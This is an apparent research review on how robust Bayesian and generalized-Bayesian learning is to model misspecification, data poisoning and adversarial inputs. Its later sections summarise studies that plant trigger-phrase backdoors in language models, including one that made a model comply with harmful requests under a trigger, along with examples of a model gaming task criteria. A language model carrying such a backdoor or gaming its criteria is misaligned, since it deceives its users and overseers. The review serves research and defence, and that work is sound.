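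On the commonsense questions, Cong and colleagues reduced the calibration error from 18.7 to 13.3 percentage points using the means alone, and to 10.1 by averaging over ten draws. These figures include a step that deletes the 10 per cent of corrections with the largest variance. An earlier variational method, BLoB, had a lower calibration error of 5.4 points but was less accurate, at 78.4 per cent.

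In the reinforcement learning experiments, the model tries each problem 16 times and learns from the difference between its correct and incorrect attempts. If all 16 fail, it learns nothing. The most successful variant draws four sets of weights from the posterior and makes four attempts with each, which produces more varied answers. It therefore uses the posterior to explore rather than to measure uncertainty. The gain is about one and a half times its standard error for OLMo 3 and nearly three times for Qwen2.5-Math, though Venkatkrishna and colleagues report that the advantage held across three repeated runs. Training took about one and a half times as long.

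### Counting each example thousands of times

In fine-tuning, the effective sample size λ is far larger than the data set. The smallest commonsense set has 640 training questions, so with λ at 500,000 each question counts about 780 times. The reinforcement learning runs used about 17,000 problems with λ at a billion, so each problem counts about 59,000 times. This is the cold posterior effect on a larger scale, and it makes the posterior so narrow that it hardly reflects the uncertainty the data leave.

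When Venkatkrishna and colleagues widened the posterior of the best reinforcement learning method by lowering λ to 100 million for OLMo 3, training collapsed and the score fell to zero. The learned widths contained little information at the start of reinforcement learning, because fewer than 8 per cent of the curvature values had moved more than 10 per cent from their initial constant during the preceding round of fine-tuning. But the method did worse than the standard one when every weight received the same fixed amount of noise, which shows that the widths mattered later.

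IVON can also fail on very small problems. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, tried it on a network with 83 weights and 200 observations. They tested 160 combinations of settings on one data set, then ran the best combination on 20 new data sets. Training diverged on 14 of the 20, even though the model was correct in every case.

The findings of Herbrich and colleagues call for some caution, because they were promoting a rival method. They also describe IVON's curvature estimate as an average of squared gradients, which matches an older algorithm that IVON was meant to improve on. Settings tuned to a single small data set may not carry over to others. Still, IVON's success on a billion-parameter model evidently doesn't make it reliable everywhere.

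### Better calibration is not evidence of robustness

These experiments come closest to testing robustness when the test questions differ from the training questions. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on elementary science questions and tested it on college-level science and mathematics. With AdamW, it answered 42.1 per cent correctly and had a calibration error of 34 percentage points. With IVON and averaging, it answered 41.8 per cent correctly and had a calibration error of 12 points. The second model made about as many mistakes as the first but was less confident in them, which helps a user who can refer doubtful cases to someone else. However, the experiment did not test robustness to corrupted training data or to questions chosen to cause errors.

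In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) went in the opposite direction from IVON and gave the whole data set the weight of a single observation. They fitted a normal distribution around a trained network, only along the few directions in which the loss curves most. For a network of about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, three directions were enough for 90 per cent intervals to cover 90 per cent of held-out data. With the usual weighting, the intervals covered only about 60 per cent, even with 50 directions.

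The coverage is good partly because Edeling and Coveney added directions until coverage of the held-out data reached the target. They then applied the method to a network with 1.6 million weights that generates chemical formulas. The original network produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts. With three directions of uncertainty, their weighting reduced the number to 4,435, while the usual weighting left it almost unchanged at 8,732. Under their weighting, the posterior also never narrows as data accumulate, so the consistency theorem doesn't apply to it.

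The language-model experiments all keep the KL divergence and the usual training loss, so none of them tests the changes that are supposed to protect against a false model. Researchers have tried robust losses and other divergences on much smaller models, such as the 50-unit regression networks, which have fewer than a thousand weights each. The largest tests of divergences other than KL appear to be on image classifiers, such as the networks for diabetic eye disease that use a Rényi divergence, and these are far smaller than GPT-2. No published test seems to combine a robust loss with a posterior over the weights of a large language model.

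Such a test would be easy to program, because IVON accepts any loss with a gradient, but it might be hard to get working. The β loss gives little weight to improbable observations, and an untrained language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives every token a probability of about 0.00002. With β = 1.25, this cuts the gradient to about 7 per cent of its usual size, so at first the loss treats all text as outliers. With β = 1.05, the gradient is 58 per cent of its usual size, but the loss protects less against real outliers. Even after training, a rare but correct name can be as improbable as an error, and the loss cannot distinguish them.

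Changing the divergence would probably make even less difference. With effective sample sizes in the billions, the posterior is so narrow that switching to a Rényi divergence would have almost the same effect as choosing a different λ.

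## Does the protection hold when an adversary supplies training data?

A bound that holds for every contaminating source q also holds for a source that an adversary designs. Under the β loss with β = 1.25, for example, an adversary who supplies 5 per cent of a large sample can move the estimated mean of a standard normal distribution by at most 0.09.

An adversary who can also delete good data does about twice as much damage. Adding five high points to 95 good ones moves the median by 0.07, whereas replacing the five lowest of 100 good points with five high ones moves it by 0.13. The shift is still limited, and it gets smaller as the adversary controls less of the data.

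But these bounds, like the PAC-Bayes bounds, limit only an average over the whole population, and rare inputs hardly affect that average. Suppose a training set of a million examples includes 200 about a rare disease, and an adversary adds 250 false ones about it. The false examples make up 0.025 per cent of the whole set but 56 per cent of the examples about the disease.

An adversary who wants one specific behaviour can give every bad example a trigger, which is a feature that no genuine example has. All the training examples with the trigger are then bad, however small their share of the total. If the attack works, the model has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger.

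### Changing a few real records

An adversary can manipulate a Bayesian posterior without inventing data. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) attacked ordinary Bayesian posteriors by deleting some real records and duplicating others. Their attacker knows the model and the data, chooses a target posterior, and searches for a limited number of changes that bring the posterior close to that target.

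One experiment tested the attack on a regression that predicts Boston house prices from 404 training records. Changing about 7 per cent of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 but left the estimated effect of a building's age almost unchanged. The attack selected similar records when the prior was different, so an attacker with plenty of data may not need to know the prior.

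The most striking example is a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses. The original posterior for the effect on profits had a mean of −4.71, and its 95 per cent interval included zero. After 20 changes, or 0.12 per cent of the data, the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. This shift could reasonably have led a policymaker to expand the loans instead of rejecting them.

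If profits were normally distributed and the two groups were equal in size, twenty changes would move the estimate by at most about half a posterior standard deviation. The actual shift was about three and a half times the standard deviation implied by the final interval, so a few businesses must have had extreme profits, which gave them a very large influence under the normal likelihood. Carreau and colleagues also found in simulations that outliers make data easier to manipulate.

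A robust loss should weaken this attack, although the paper did not test one. But if the extreme profits are real, a robust loss would also misstate the effect on average profit. Removing duplicates is not a reliable defence either, because real data also contain duplicates and an attacker can choose to only delete records.

### A robust posterior from data on many machines

In federated learning, several data owners, called clients, train one model together without showing each other their data. Nobody can inspect the whole training set, so bad data are harder to find. Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Generalised Variational Inference*, adapted GVI to this setting. Their method repeats these steps:

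1. The server sends its current posterior to every client. In the first round, this is the prior.
2. Each client divides out its own earlier contribution. What remains is the cavity distribution, which reflects the prior and the other clients' data.
3. The client solves a GVI problem on its own data, using the cavity distribution as its prior and a loss and divergence of its choice.
4. The client compares its new posterior with the server's and sends back the log of their ratio, multiplied by a damping factor. With M clients, 1/M is a stable choice.
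5. The server adds the clients' contributions together and solves another GVI problem, this time with the original prior, to obtain its next posterior.

Without step 2, each client would count its own data again in every round, and the posterior would become too confident. If the method uses KL divergences throughout and converges, the result is at least a local solution of the GVI problem for the pooled data.

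Mildner and colleagues proved that the server's posterior is robust to outliers if every client's loss is robust in every round. To define robustness, they move a share ε of the data to the most damaging point z. The rate at which the loss changes as ε rises from zero must stay below a limit γ(θ) for every z, and the prior density times γ(θ) must be bounded above and have a finite integral. The theorem also requires that the prior density be bounded above, that the loss be bounded below, that the server and clients use KL divergences, and that the search cover all distributions.

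Like an influence function, this definition covers only tiny amounts of contamination, so it doesn't measure the damage that 10 per cent contamination would do. The theorem also doesn't cover the paper's own neural networks, which use independent normal distributions for the weights and, in the most accurate version, a Rényi divergence.

A dishonest client is a bigger problem because it can skip the robust loss and send a false update, and the server adds up whatever the clients send. Mildner and colleagues leave such attacks to future work but suggest replacing the sum with a robust way of combining updates.

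Federated generalized variational inference (GVI) did well against accidental errors. In one simulation, a quarter of the 100 observations came from a contaminating source. Federated GVI recovered the mean of the good data, but maximum likelihood and the standard federated method, partitioned variational inference (PVI), did not.

They then trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10 per cent of the training labels wrong. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

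| Method | 10 clients | 3 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, without a posterior | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| PVI, with the log score and KL divergence | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Federated GVI, new divergence only | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Federated GVI, robust loss only | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Federated GVI, both changes | 97.5% | 98.1% |

With three clients, changing the loss again helped more than changing the divergence. The robust loss cut PVI's errors by 41 per cent, and the Rényi divergence cut them by 14 per cent. The version with both changes reached 98.1 per cent accuracy, the same as GVI on a single machine. The table somewhat overstates every method's accuracy, because it reports each one's best round on the test images.

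Mildner and colleagues split FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, among three clients and varied the share of randomly switched labels. They report that federated GVI significantly outperformed the competing methods, and that it also did so on forest cover data with no added errors.

None of these experiments included an adversary who chose which labels to change. Mildner and colleagues also warn that a robust method may discard rare cases that represent minority groups. An attacker could exploit this weakness, because genuine examples to which the model assigns low probability would do less to counter false ones.

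### When the network learns the bad examples

The robust loss in the image experiments was generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed for classifiers. If p is the probability that the network gives to the training label, the loss is

ℓ = (1 − p^δ)/δ

As δ falls to 0, this becomes the log score. At δ = 1 it is 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise between the two because absolute error is robust to wrong labels but can work poorly for training deep networks on difficult data.

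The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the log score multiplied by p^δ, where p is the probability the network assigns to the label. The loss therefore discounts a bad example only while that probability is low. With δ = 0.7, a probability of 0.01 gives the example a weight of 0.04, but if the network learns the example and raises the probability to 0.99, the weight also rises to 0.99.

Whether the network learns the bad examples depends on whether it can distinguish them from good ones. Suppose a tenth of a set of identical cat pictures are labeled "dog". The network must make the same prediction for all of them. Under the log score, the best probability for "cat" is 0.9. With δ = 0.7 it is 0.9993, so the wrong labels have almost no effect.

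If every picture is different and the network is flexible enough, it can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. The training loss is then zero, the lowest possible value under both the robust loss and the log score. In this case, the robust loss only slows the fitting of wrong labels. In a simple model where training adjusts the log odds of one bad label independently of everything else, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about seven times as long with δ = 0.7 as with the log score.

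The divergence term can help, because a network usually has to move its weights further from the prior to fit an odd label. With δ = 0.7, fitting one example can lower the total loss by at most 1.43, however improbable its label was. Under the log score, the reduction is 23 for a label with an initial probability of one in ten billion. A robust loss therefore reduces the benefit of memorising isolated errors.

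This protection is much weaker against bad examples that share a trigger. A single rule that fits 250 such examples can lower the loss by up to 357, which can easily outweigh the increase in divergence from learning the rule. An effective sample size far above the real one, as in the language-model experiments with IVON, also multiplies the reduction in the loss but leaves the divergence unchanged.

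The MNIST results match the favourable case, in which nothing in an image reveals that its label is wrong. Even PVI classified about 96 per cent of test images correctly after training on 10 per cent wrong labels. However, Mildner and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images and didn't count how many wrong labels the network had fitted, so their results don't show whether the robust loss prevented memorisation or only reduced its effect on new images. Zhang and Sabuncu also reported good accuracy on three image collections to which they had added artificial label errors.

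In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested a less favourable case on MNIST. They fine-tuned a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that all had the label 7 and a white patch in one corner. The network generalized from these wrong labels and almost always classified new images of the same digits as 7 if they had the patch.

They did not try a robust loss. It would probably have slowed the network's learning of the trigger but not prevented it, because every training image with the patch in that corner had the wrong label.

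### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Companies train language models on text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of this text, which would make attacks harder as training sets grew.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

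The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues tried to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

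These attacks had simple goals, and more complex behaviour might require more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors in their pretrained models survive the safety training that companies normally apply afterwards. In some experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

The results are consistent with the contamination bounds. For the largest model, ε is about 0.0000016, so a bound proportional to ε implies that average behaviour hardly changes, and the model did behave normally without the trigger. But the bound gets tighter as the training set grows, while the attack remains equally easy. For this kind of attack, the bad examples should be compared with the good examples that share their distinctive features, and when the trigger is new, there are no such good examples.

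### More clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean data made an attack more effective. In one experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German.

They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, which cut the poisoned share from 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. After training on this mixture, the model gave German answers to 72 per cent of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. When they kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the effect peaked at 59 per cent with 30 per cent of the lists poisoned, and disappeared when all or none of them were.

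The same thing happened with the digits. When the network was trained without clean images of 0 to 4, it classified only 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 per cent, even though it reduced the poisoned share of the training set from 20 to about 4 per cent.

In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for a task under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that prompt. The rate was 15.7 per cent when the poisoned examples made up 20 per cent of the data and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks.

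Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression. Every poisoned example contains both the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data can't show which of them goes with German. A penalty on large coefficients favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In their model, the share of the behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger in ordinary conversation is

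L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, s is the similarity of the two tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants that reflect the penalty. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76 per cent.

The penalty in this regression has the same effect as a normal prior on the coefficients, so the mean of an ordinary Bayesian posterior would behave the same way. A prior that limits overfitting can therefore hide a poisoned feature until clean data reveal it.

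The effect has limits. Apart from the digit experiments, the tests used two small language models and poisoned data that the researchers had built. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none, and a model trained on enough poisoned lists, with no clean data, still learned to answer in German. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the usual adaptive optimiser with plain gradient descent, the German backdoor did not appear.

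Even so, an upper bound that rises with ε can be true and still predict the damage poorly. Adding clean data lowers ε and tightens the bound, but in these experiments it created the backdoor. Testing a suspicious batch on its own can also miss the danger, since the harm may appear only after the batch is mixed with other data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify each batch's source before combining the batches, but have not tested this.

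### Can a tiny change to the model reverse the conclusion?

A poisoning attack changes the data, but Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, studied changes to the model instead. Their first theorem covers every model within a given total variation distance of the original, however small. If the data are precise enough, some of these models give posterior estimates at or beyond either end of the range that the original prior allowed. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this. The main condition is that the original model gives very small regions of the data space very small probabilities, as most continuous models do.

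In their example, an analyst wants the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 and has one observation, at 0.5. The parameter θ also lies between 0 and 1, and the mean is close to 1 when θ is. Under the first model, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The second model is almost identical, but for every θ below 0.999, its density is a billion times lower in a narrow gap around 0.5. Only values of θ above 0.999 still explain the observation well, so the estimate moves close to 1. The gap can be so narrow that no realistic experiment would distinguish the two models.

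The second theorem gives a similar result for analysts who fix only some features of the prior, such as the distribution of the first k moments of the unknown distribution (its mean, mean square and so on). However large k is, the choice of the remaining features can move the estimated mean anywhere between 0 and 1 if the data are precise enough.

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but deny that it matters in practice. They argue that the gaps have to be exactly where the observations are, which nobody could know beforehand, and that nobody would believe such a model after seeing the data. In their example, four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 give a posterior mean of 0.26. Cutting gaps at those four points for every θ below 0.99 moves the posterior mean above 0.99, even though four observations that low would then have a probability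 of about 10⁻³⁸.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that robust Bayesian analysis always involves finding the worst prior given the data, so this objection would rule out the whole approach. They also argue that the instability comes with the ability to learn. In one example, the analyst estimates the probability that a value exceeds 0.75, and the allowed priors put that probability at 0.5 or less on average. If the candidate distributions can differ from a reference distribution by up to 1 per cent in the probability of each observation, the highest possible posterior estimate is 0.88 after 100 observations and practically 1 after 1,000. If the candidates all give the data the same probability, the estimate is stable, but the analyst learns nothing from the data.

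Wallstrom and Higdon's objection is convincing for an analyst who chooses a model honestly before seeing the data. The theorems describe a worst case within a very large set of models, most of which are of no practical interest. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, also notes that the result depends on the class of priors and the measure of robustness. Wasserman, however, still considered the challenge unanswered at the end of 2013, in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013).

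In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) later described a version that doesn't tailor the model to the observations. Suppose a coin is fair, but an analyst's prior allows only chances of heads between 0.6 and 0.9. As tosses accumulate, the posterior approaches 0.6. A second analyst starts with the same prior but moves just one millionth of its probability to exactly 0.5, and after 2,000 tosses is almost certain that the coin is fair.

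The statistician Christian Hennig objected in the comments that a sensible analyst would never give zero probability to a serious candidate. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that such an analyst is safe if the model is correct and the parameter space is bounded, but said that under a false model even a smooth prior is not robust in their sense. But the sensitivity is welcome in the coin example, because the second analyst reaches the right answer.

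*Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) builds on earlier proofs that small changes in the prior or in the fit to the data produce proportionally small changes in the posterior. The earlier work also showed that a more concentrated posterior can be more sensitive to such changes. These results don't rule out the gaps, because a narrow gap is a small change in total variation but a huge change in the log likelihood of an observation inside it.

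A robust loss limits the effect of each gap. Under a standard normal model, a billionfold drop in density at one observation adds 20.7 to the log score but at most 3.2 to the β loss with β = 1.25. This helps explain why Jewson and colleagues could prove that the β loss gives stable predictions under small changes in total variation. But their bound includes terms that need not vanish if someone chooses the gaps to match the sample. A gap at each of 100 observations would still add about 280 to the total β loss, enough to rule out the best parameter in favour of a much worse one.

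Wallstrom and Higdon's defence depends on nobody tailoring the model to the data. It therefore gives no reason to expect protection against poisoning, where an attacker crafts data with the model in mind, as Carreau and colleagues did with 20 of the 16,560 businesses.

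## Does the protection hold when an adversary chooses the input?

An attacker who can't touch the training data may still choose the inputs that a trained network receives. In *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, Husain and Knoblauch (2022) proved that ordinary and generalized posteriors solve a game against an adversary who changes the loss of each parameter value. They concluded that such procedures are "adversarially robust", but their result doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the network's inputs.

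### The game behind the KL divergence

The game comes from another way of writing the KL divergence. For any function h of the parameters,

E_q[h(θ)] − log E_p[exp h(θ)] = KL(q ‖ p(θ)) − KL(q ‖ p_h)

Here E_p is the average over the prior, and p_h is the prior multiplied by exp h and rescaled. The last term is zero if p_h equals q and positive otherwise, so the largest possible value of the left-hand side is KL(q ‖ p(θ)). Let L(θ) be the total loss on the training data. Putting this maximum in place of the KL divergence turns the problem that defines the posterior into

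min over q of max over h of { E_q[L(θ) + h(θ)] − log E_p[exp h(θ)] }

The analyst chooses the posterior q, and an imaginary adversary adds h(θ) to the loss of each parameter value θ, subject to a penalty that depends on the prior. The penalty is 4.3 for adding 5 to the loss of parameters that hold half the prior probability, but only 0.14 for parameters that hold a thousandth of it. The adversary can therefore raise the expected loss with little penalty when the posterior puts most of its weight on parameters with little prior probability.

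A coin's chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, and one toss comes up heads. The adversary's best response to the Bayesian posterior is log(q/p), which incurs no penalty here.

| Chance of heads | Loss after one head | Adversary's addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.386 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3/4 | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.693 |

The adversary makes both values equally bad, so the analyst can't gain by moving probability from one to the other.

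*Optimization-centric Generalizations of Bayesian Inference* (Knoblauch, 2021) describes this link between Bayesian inference and adversarial robustness as previously unknown. However, *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) had already derived the same kind of game for the KL version, with an agent that maximises expected utility minus a KL penalty for departing from its default behaviour. Husain and Knoblauch also cover generalized posteriors and GVI.

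The adversary is another way of writing the penalty, not a model of an attacker. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) shows this for a related family of penalties, where the adversary's best move is the gradient of the information penalty already in the decision maker's objective.

The game therefore has little bearing on attacks on inputs, because its objective doesn't include new inputs. If the adversary adds the same amount c to every parameter's loss, the penalty is also c and the adversary gains nothing. But an altered image that fools every network in the posterior equally is the ideal attack. The theorem also covers ordinary Bayes with the log score, which is sensitive to outliers, so it doesn't imply protection against them either.

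### How small changes fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. For images, a common rule is that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by more than a radius r. The simplest attack takes one step:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by a fixed amount r in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

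Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a classifier computes log odds as a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, as in a small colour photograph, with each weight either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing every pixel by 8/255, about 3 per cent of the scale, in the worst direction lowers the log odds of the right answer by 4.8, which reduces a probability of 95 per cent to 13 per cent. Changing each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts the log odds by only 0.09.

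### Why averaging might cancel an attack

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from many settings of its weights, so the changes an attacker causes in those predictions might cancel. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the weights have independent standard normal priors, and x₂ is zero in all the training data. The data determine w₁ but leave w₂ at its prior. An attacker who changes x₂ can move the prediction of any single draw from the posterior, but the average over draws stays the same because w₂ has mean zero.

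Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved a version of this for networks:

1. The data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of possible images. If a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, the loss can rise only in directions that leave it.
2. In an infinitely wide network, every such setting of the weights has a counterpart with the same loss and the opposite gradient off the surface.
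3. When the surface is flat, the posterior average of these gradients is zero, so an attack that follows the average gradient has no direction to move in.

The proof requires infinite width, unlimited data lying on a flat surface, zero loss and the exact posterior. No real network meets all of these conditions. Photographs, for instance, don't fill a flat subspace exactly, and the posterior need not be symmetric in directions where the training data vary. A zero gradient also covers only very small changes to an input, so a larger change may still do harm.

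Bortolussi and colleagues nevertheless reported that real Bayesian networks resisted attacks on handwritten digits and clothing pictures, including attacks that didn't use gradients.

### What happened when the attacks worked

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind this and other claims of robustness. The table compares the accuracy first reported on attacked MNIST digits with the accuracy after Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks.

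| Inference method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Independent normal weights | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Independent normal weights | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The original attacks had failed for several reasons. Very large scores inside the network caused numerical overflow, so the computed gradient was zero for many images and gave no indication of how to change them. The code also applied softmax twice, when converting scores into probabilities. And it averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.

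The last error weakens an attack because of the Jensen gap. Suppose ten networks each give the right one of two labels a probability of 0.9. Lowering one network's probability to one in ten billion raises the average log score by 2.3, but the averaged prediction still gives the right label a probability of 0.81. Lowering all ten to 0.4 makes the averaged prediction wrong, yet raises the average log score by only 0.8. An attack that maximizes the average log score would therefore make the first change, which leaves the averaged prediction right.

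Feng and colleagues found other faults in two more studies. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that uncertainty could reveal attacked photographs of cats and dogs, but their code cropped the comparison images wrongly and let information leak between test images. When Feng and colleagues corrected the code, detection was no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty in 2021, but computed each attack against only one network drawn at random from the posterior. Under a corrected attack with r = 0.3, their method's accuracy on MNIST was 0.04 per cent.

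Feng and colleagues recommend catching such faults by increasing the radius until the model fails. An attacker with a large enough radius can turn every image into the same grey square, so if the model still seems accurate, that is a sign that the attack is broken.

They then trained their own networks with four inference methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo; independent normals; Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units when predicting; and function-space variational inference, which compares distributions over functions instead of over weights. The attacker knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior. The table gives accuracy before and after the PGD attack, for a four-layer network on the first two data sets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

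| Method | MNIST, r = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, r = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.3% → 6.7% | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% → 0.5% | 93.0% → 5.4% | 94.1% → 4.2% |
| Independent normal weights | 99.2% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 94.8% → 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 93.5% → 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% → 1.1% | 92.3% → 8.0% | 93.5% → 4.7% |

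Random guessing would get 10 per cent. The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary one, even at smaller radii. The poor approximations that complicate the cold posterior results can't fully explain this, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo failed too.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. It doesn't contradict Bortolussi and colleagues' theorem, which Feng and colleagues accept for the infinite limit. No published reply seems to defend the original experiments. All the networks used an ordinary likelihood, so the tests don't directly cover robust losses or a Rényi divergence. But methods that use either one still evaluate the loss only at the training inputs, so there is little reason to expect them to control how a network behaves near those inputs.

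### Attacking the uncertainty

A network that makes mistakes could still be safe if it refused to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They had the network refuse the images with the highest uncertainty, then averaged its accuracy on the rest over refusal rates from 0 to 99 per cent. A perfect detector would score 87.5 per cent, a random one 50 per cent and the worst possible one 12.5 per cent.

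Feng and colleagues' attack used 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. Every method except Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored between 17 and 29 per cent, because the network's uncertainty was lower for the attacked images than for the clean ones, so it rejected the clean ones first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60 per cent on MNIST and 41 per cent on FashionMNIST. The MNIST score is slightly above chance, so Feng and colleagues overstate the result when they say that detection failed completely for every method.

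In the third task, networks had to refuse images of the wrong kind, such as clothing shown to a network trained on digits. Without an attack, they scored 75 to 84 per cent. When Feng and colleagues altered the clothing images to lower the network's uncertainty, scores fell to 45 to 47 per cent with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 15 to 21 per cent with the other methods.

An attacker can also aim for a particular prediction. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, describe two such attacks. The first moves any average under the posterior predictive, such as its mean or an expected utility, towards a chosen value. The second searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

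KL(π_A ‖ p(y | x′, data))

where π_A is the whole distribution that the attacker wants the model to predict. The attacker can therefore make the model overconfident or needlessly unsure. Both attacks follow gradients that the attacker estimates from posterior draws, so they also work on models whose posterior has no formula. The second gradient is an average of ratios, which simple sampling estimates with a bias, and Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes.

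In one of their simulations, an attack succeeds even though the model and posterior are exact. The outcome is normal with variance 1, and its mean depends on two standard normal inputs with slopes −1 and 2. The attacker can raise the predicted mean from about 0 to 3 by moving the input a distance of 1.34 from (0, 0) in the right direction. With 700 training observations, this raises the predictive standard deviation only from 1 to about 1.001, which is too little to reveal the attack. The prediction is correct for the altered input, but the actual outcome still depends on the original input.

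### Certifying one input at a time

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't search well enough. A certificate is a proof that no input in a given set can cause an error. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, take a set T of possible inputs, such as all images within r of a given one, and a set S of safe outputs. They define two kinds of robustness:

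- Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that gives a safe output for every input in T.
- Decision robustness holds if the decision based on the averaged prediction is safe for every input in T.

Probabilistic robustness can differ greatly from the robustness of the averaged prediction. Suppose the posterior contains three equally probable networks, and each makes an error at a different point in T. The probabilistic robustness is zero, but the averaged prediction may be right throughout T because at least two of the three networks are right at every point.

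To bound the first quantity, Wicker and colleagues draw boxes of weights, in which each weight can take any value in an interval. They pass the intervals for the weights and inputs through the network together. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 0.4 and 0.6, the product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. If the final interval lies inside S, every network in the box is safe, and the posterior probability of all the safe boxes together is a lower bound. For decisions, they divide the space of weights into boxes and average the extreme outputs of each. The bounds hold for whichever posterior the analyst uses, exact or approximate.

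In one example, the network classified signs as speed limits or warnings, and the input was a photograph of a 50 km/h sign. For every image within 2/255 of the photograph, the averaged probability of "speed limit" was at least 0.81, so no adversarial example exists in that range. For every image within the same distance of a nonsense sign, the probability of each class stayed below 0.75, which certifies that the network remains uncertain there. Feng and colleagues' attacks removed this uncertainty in uncertified networks.

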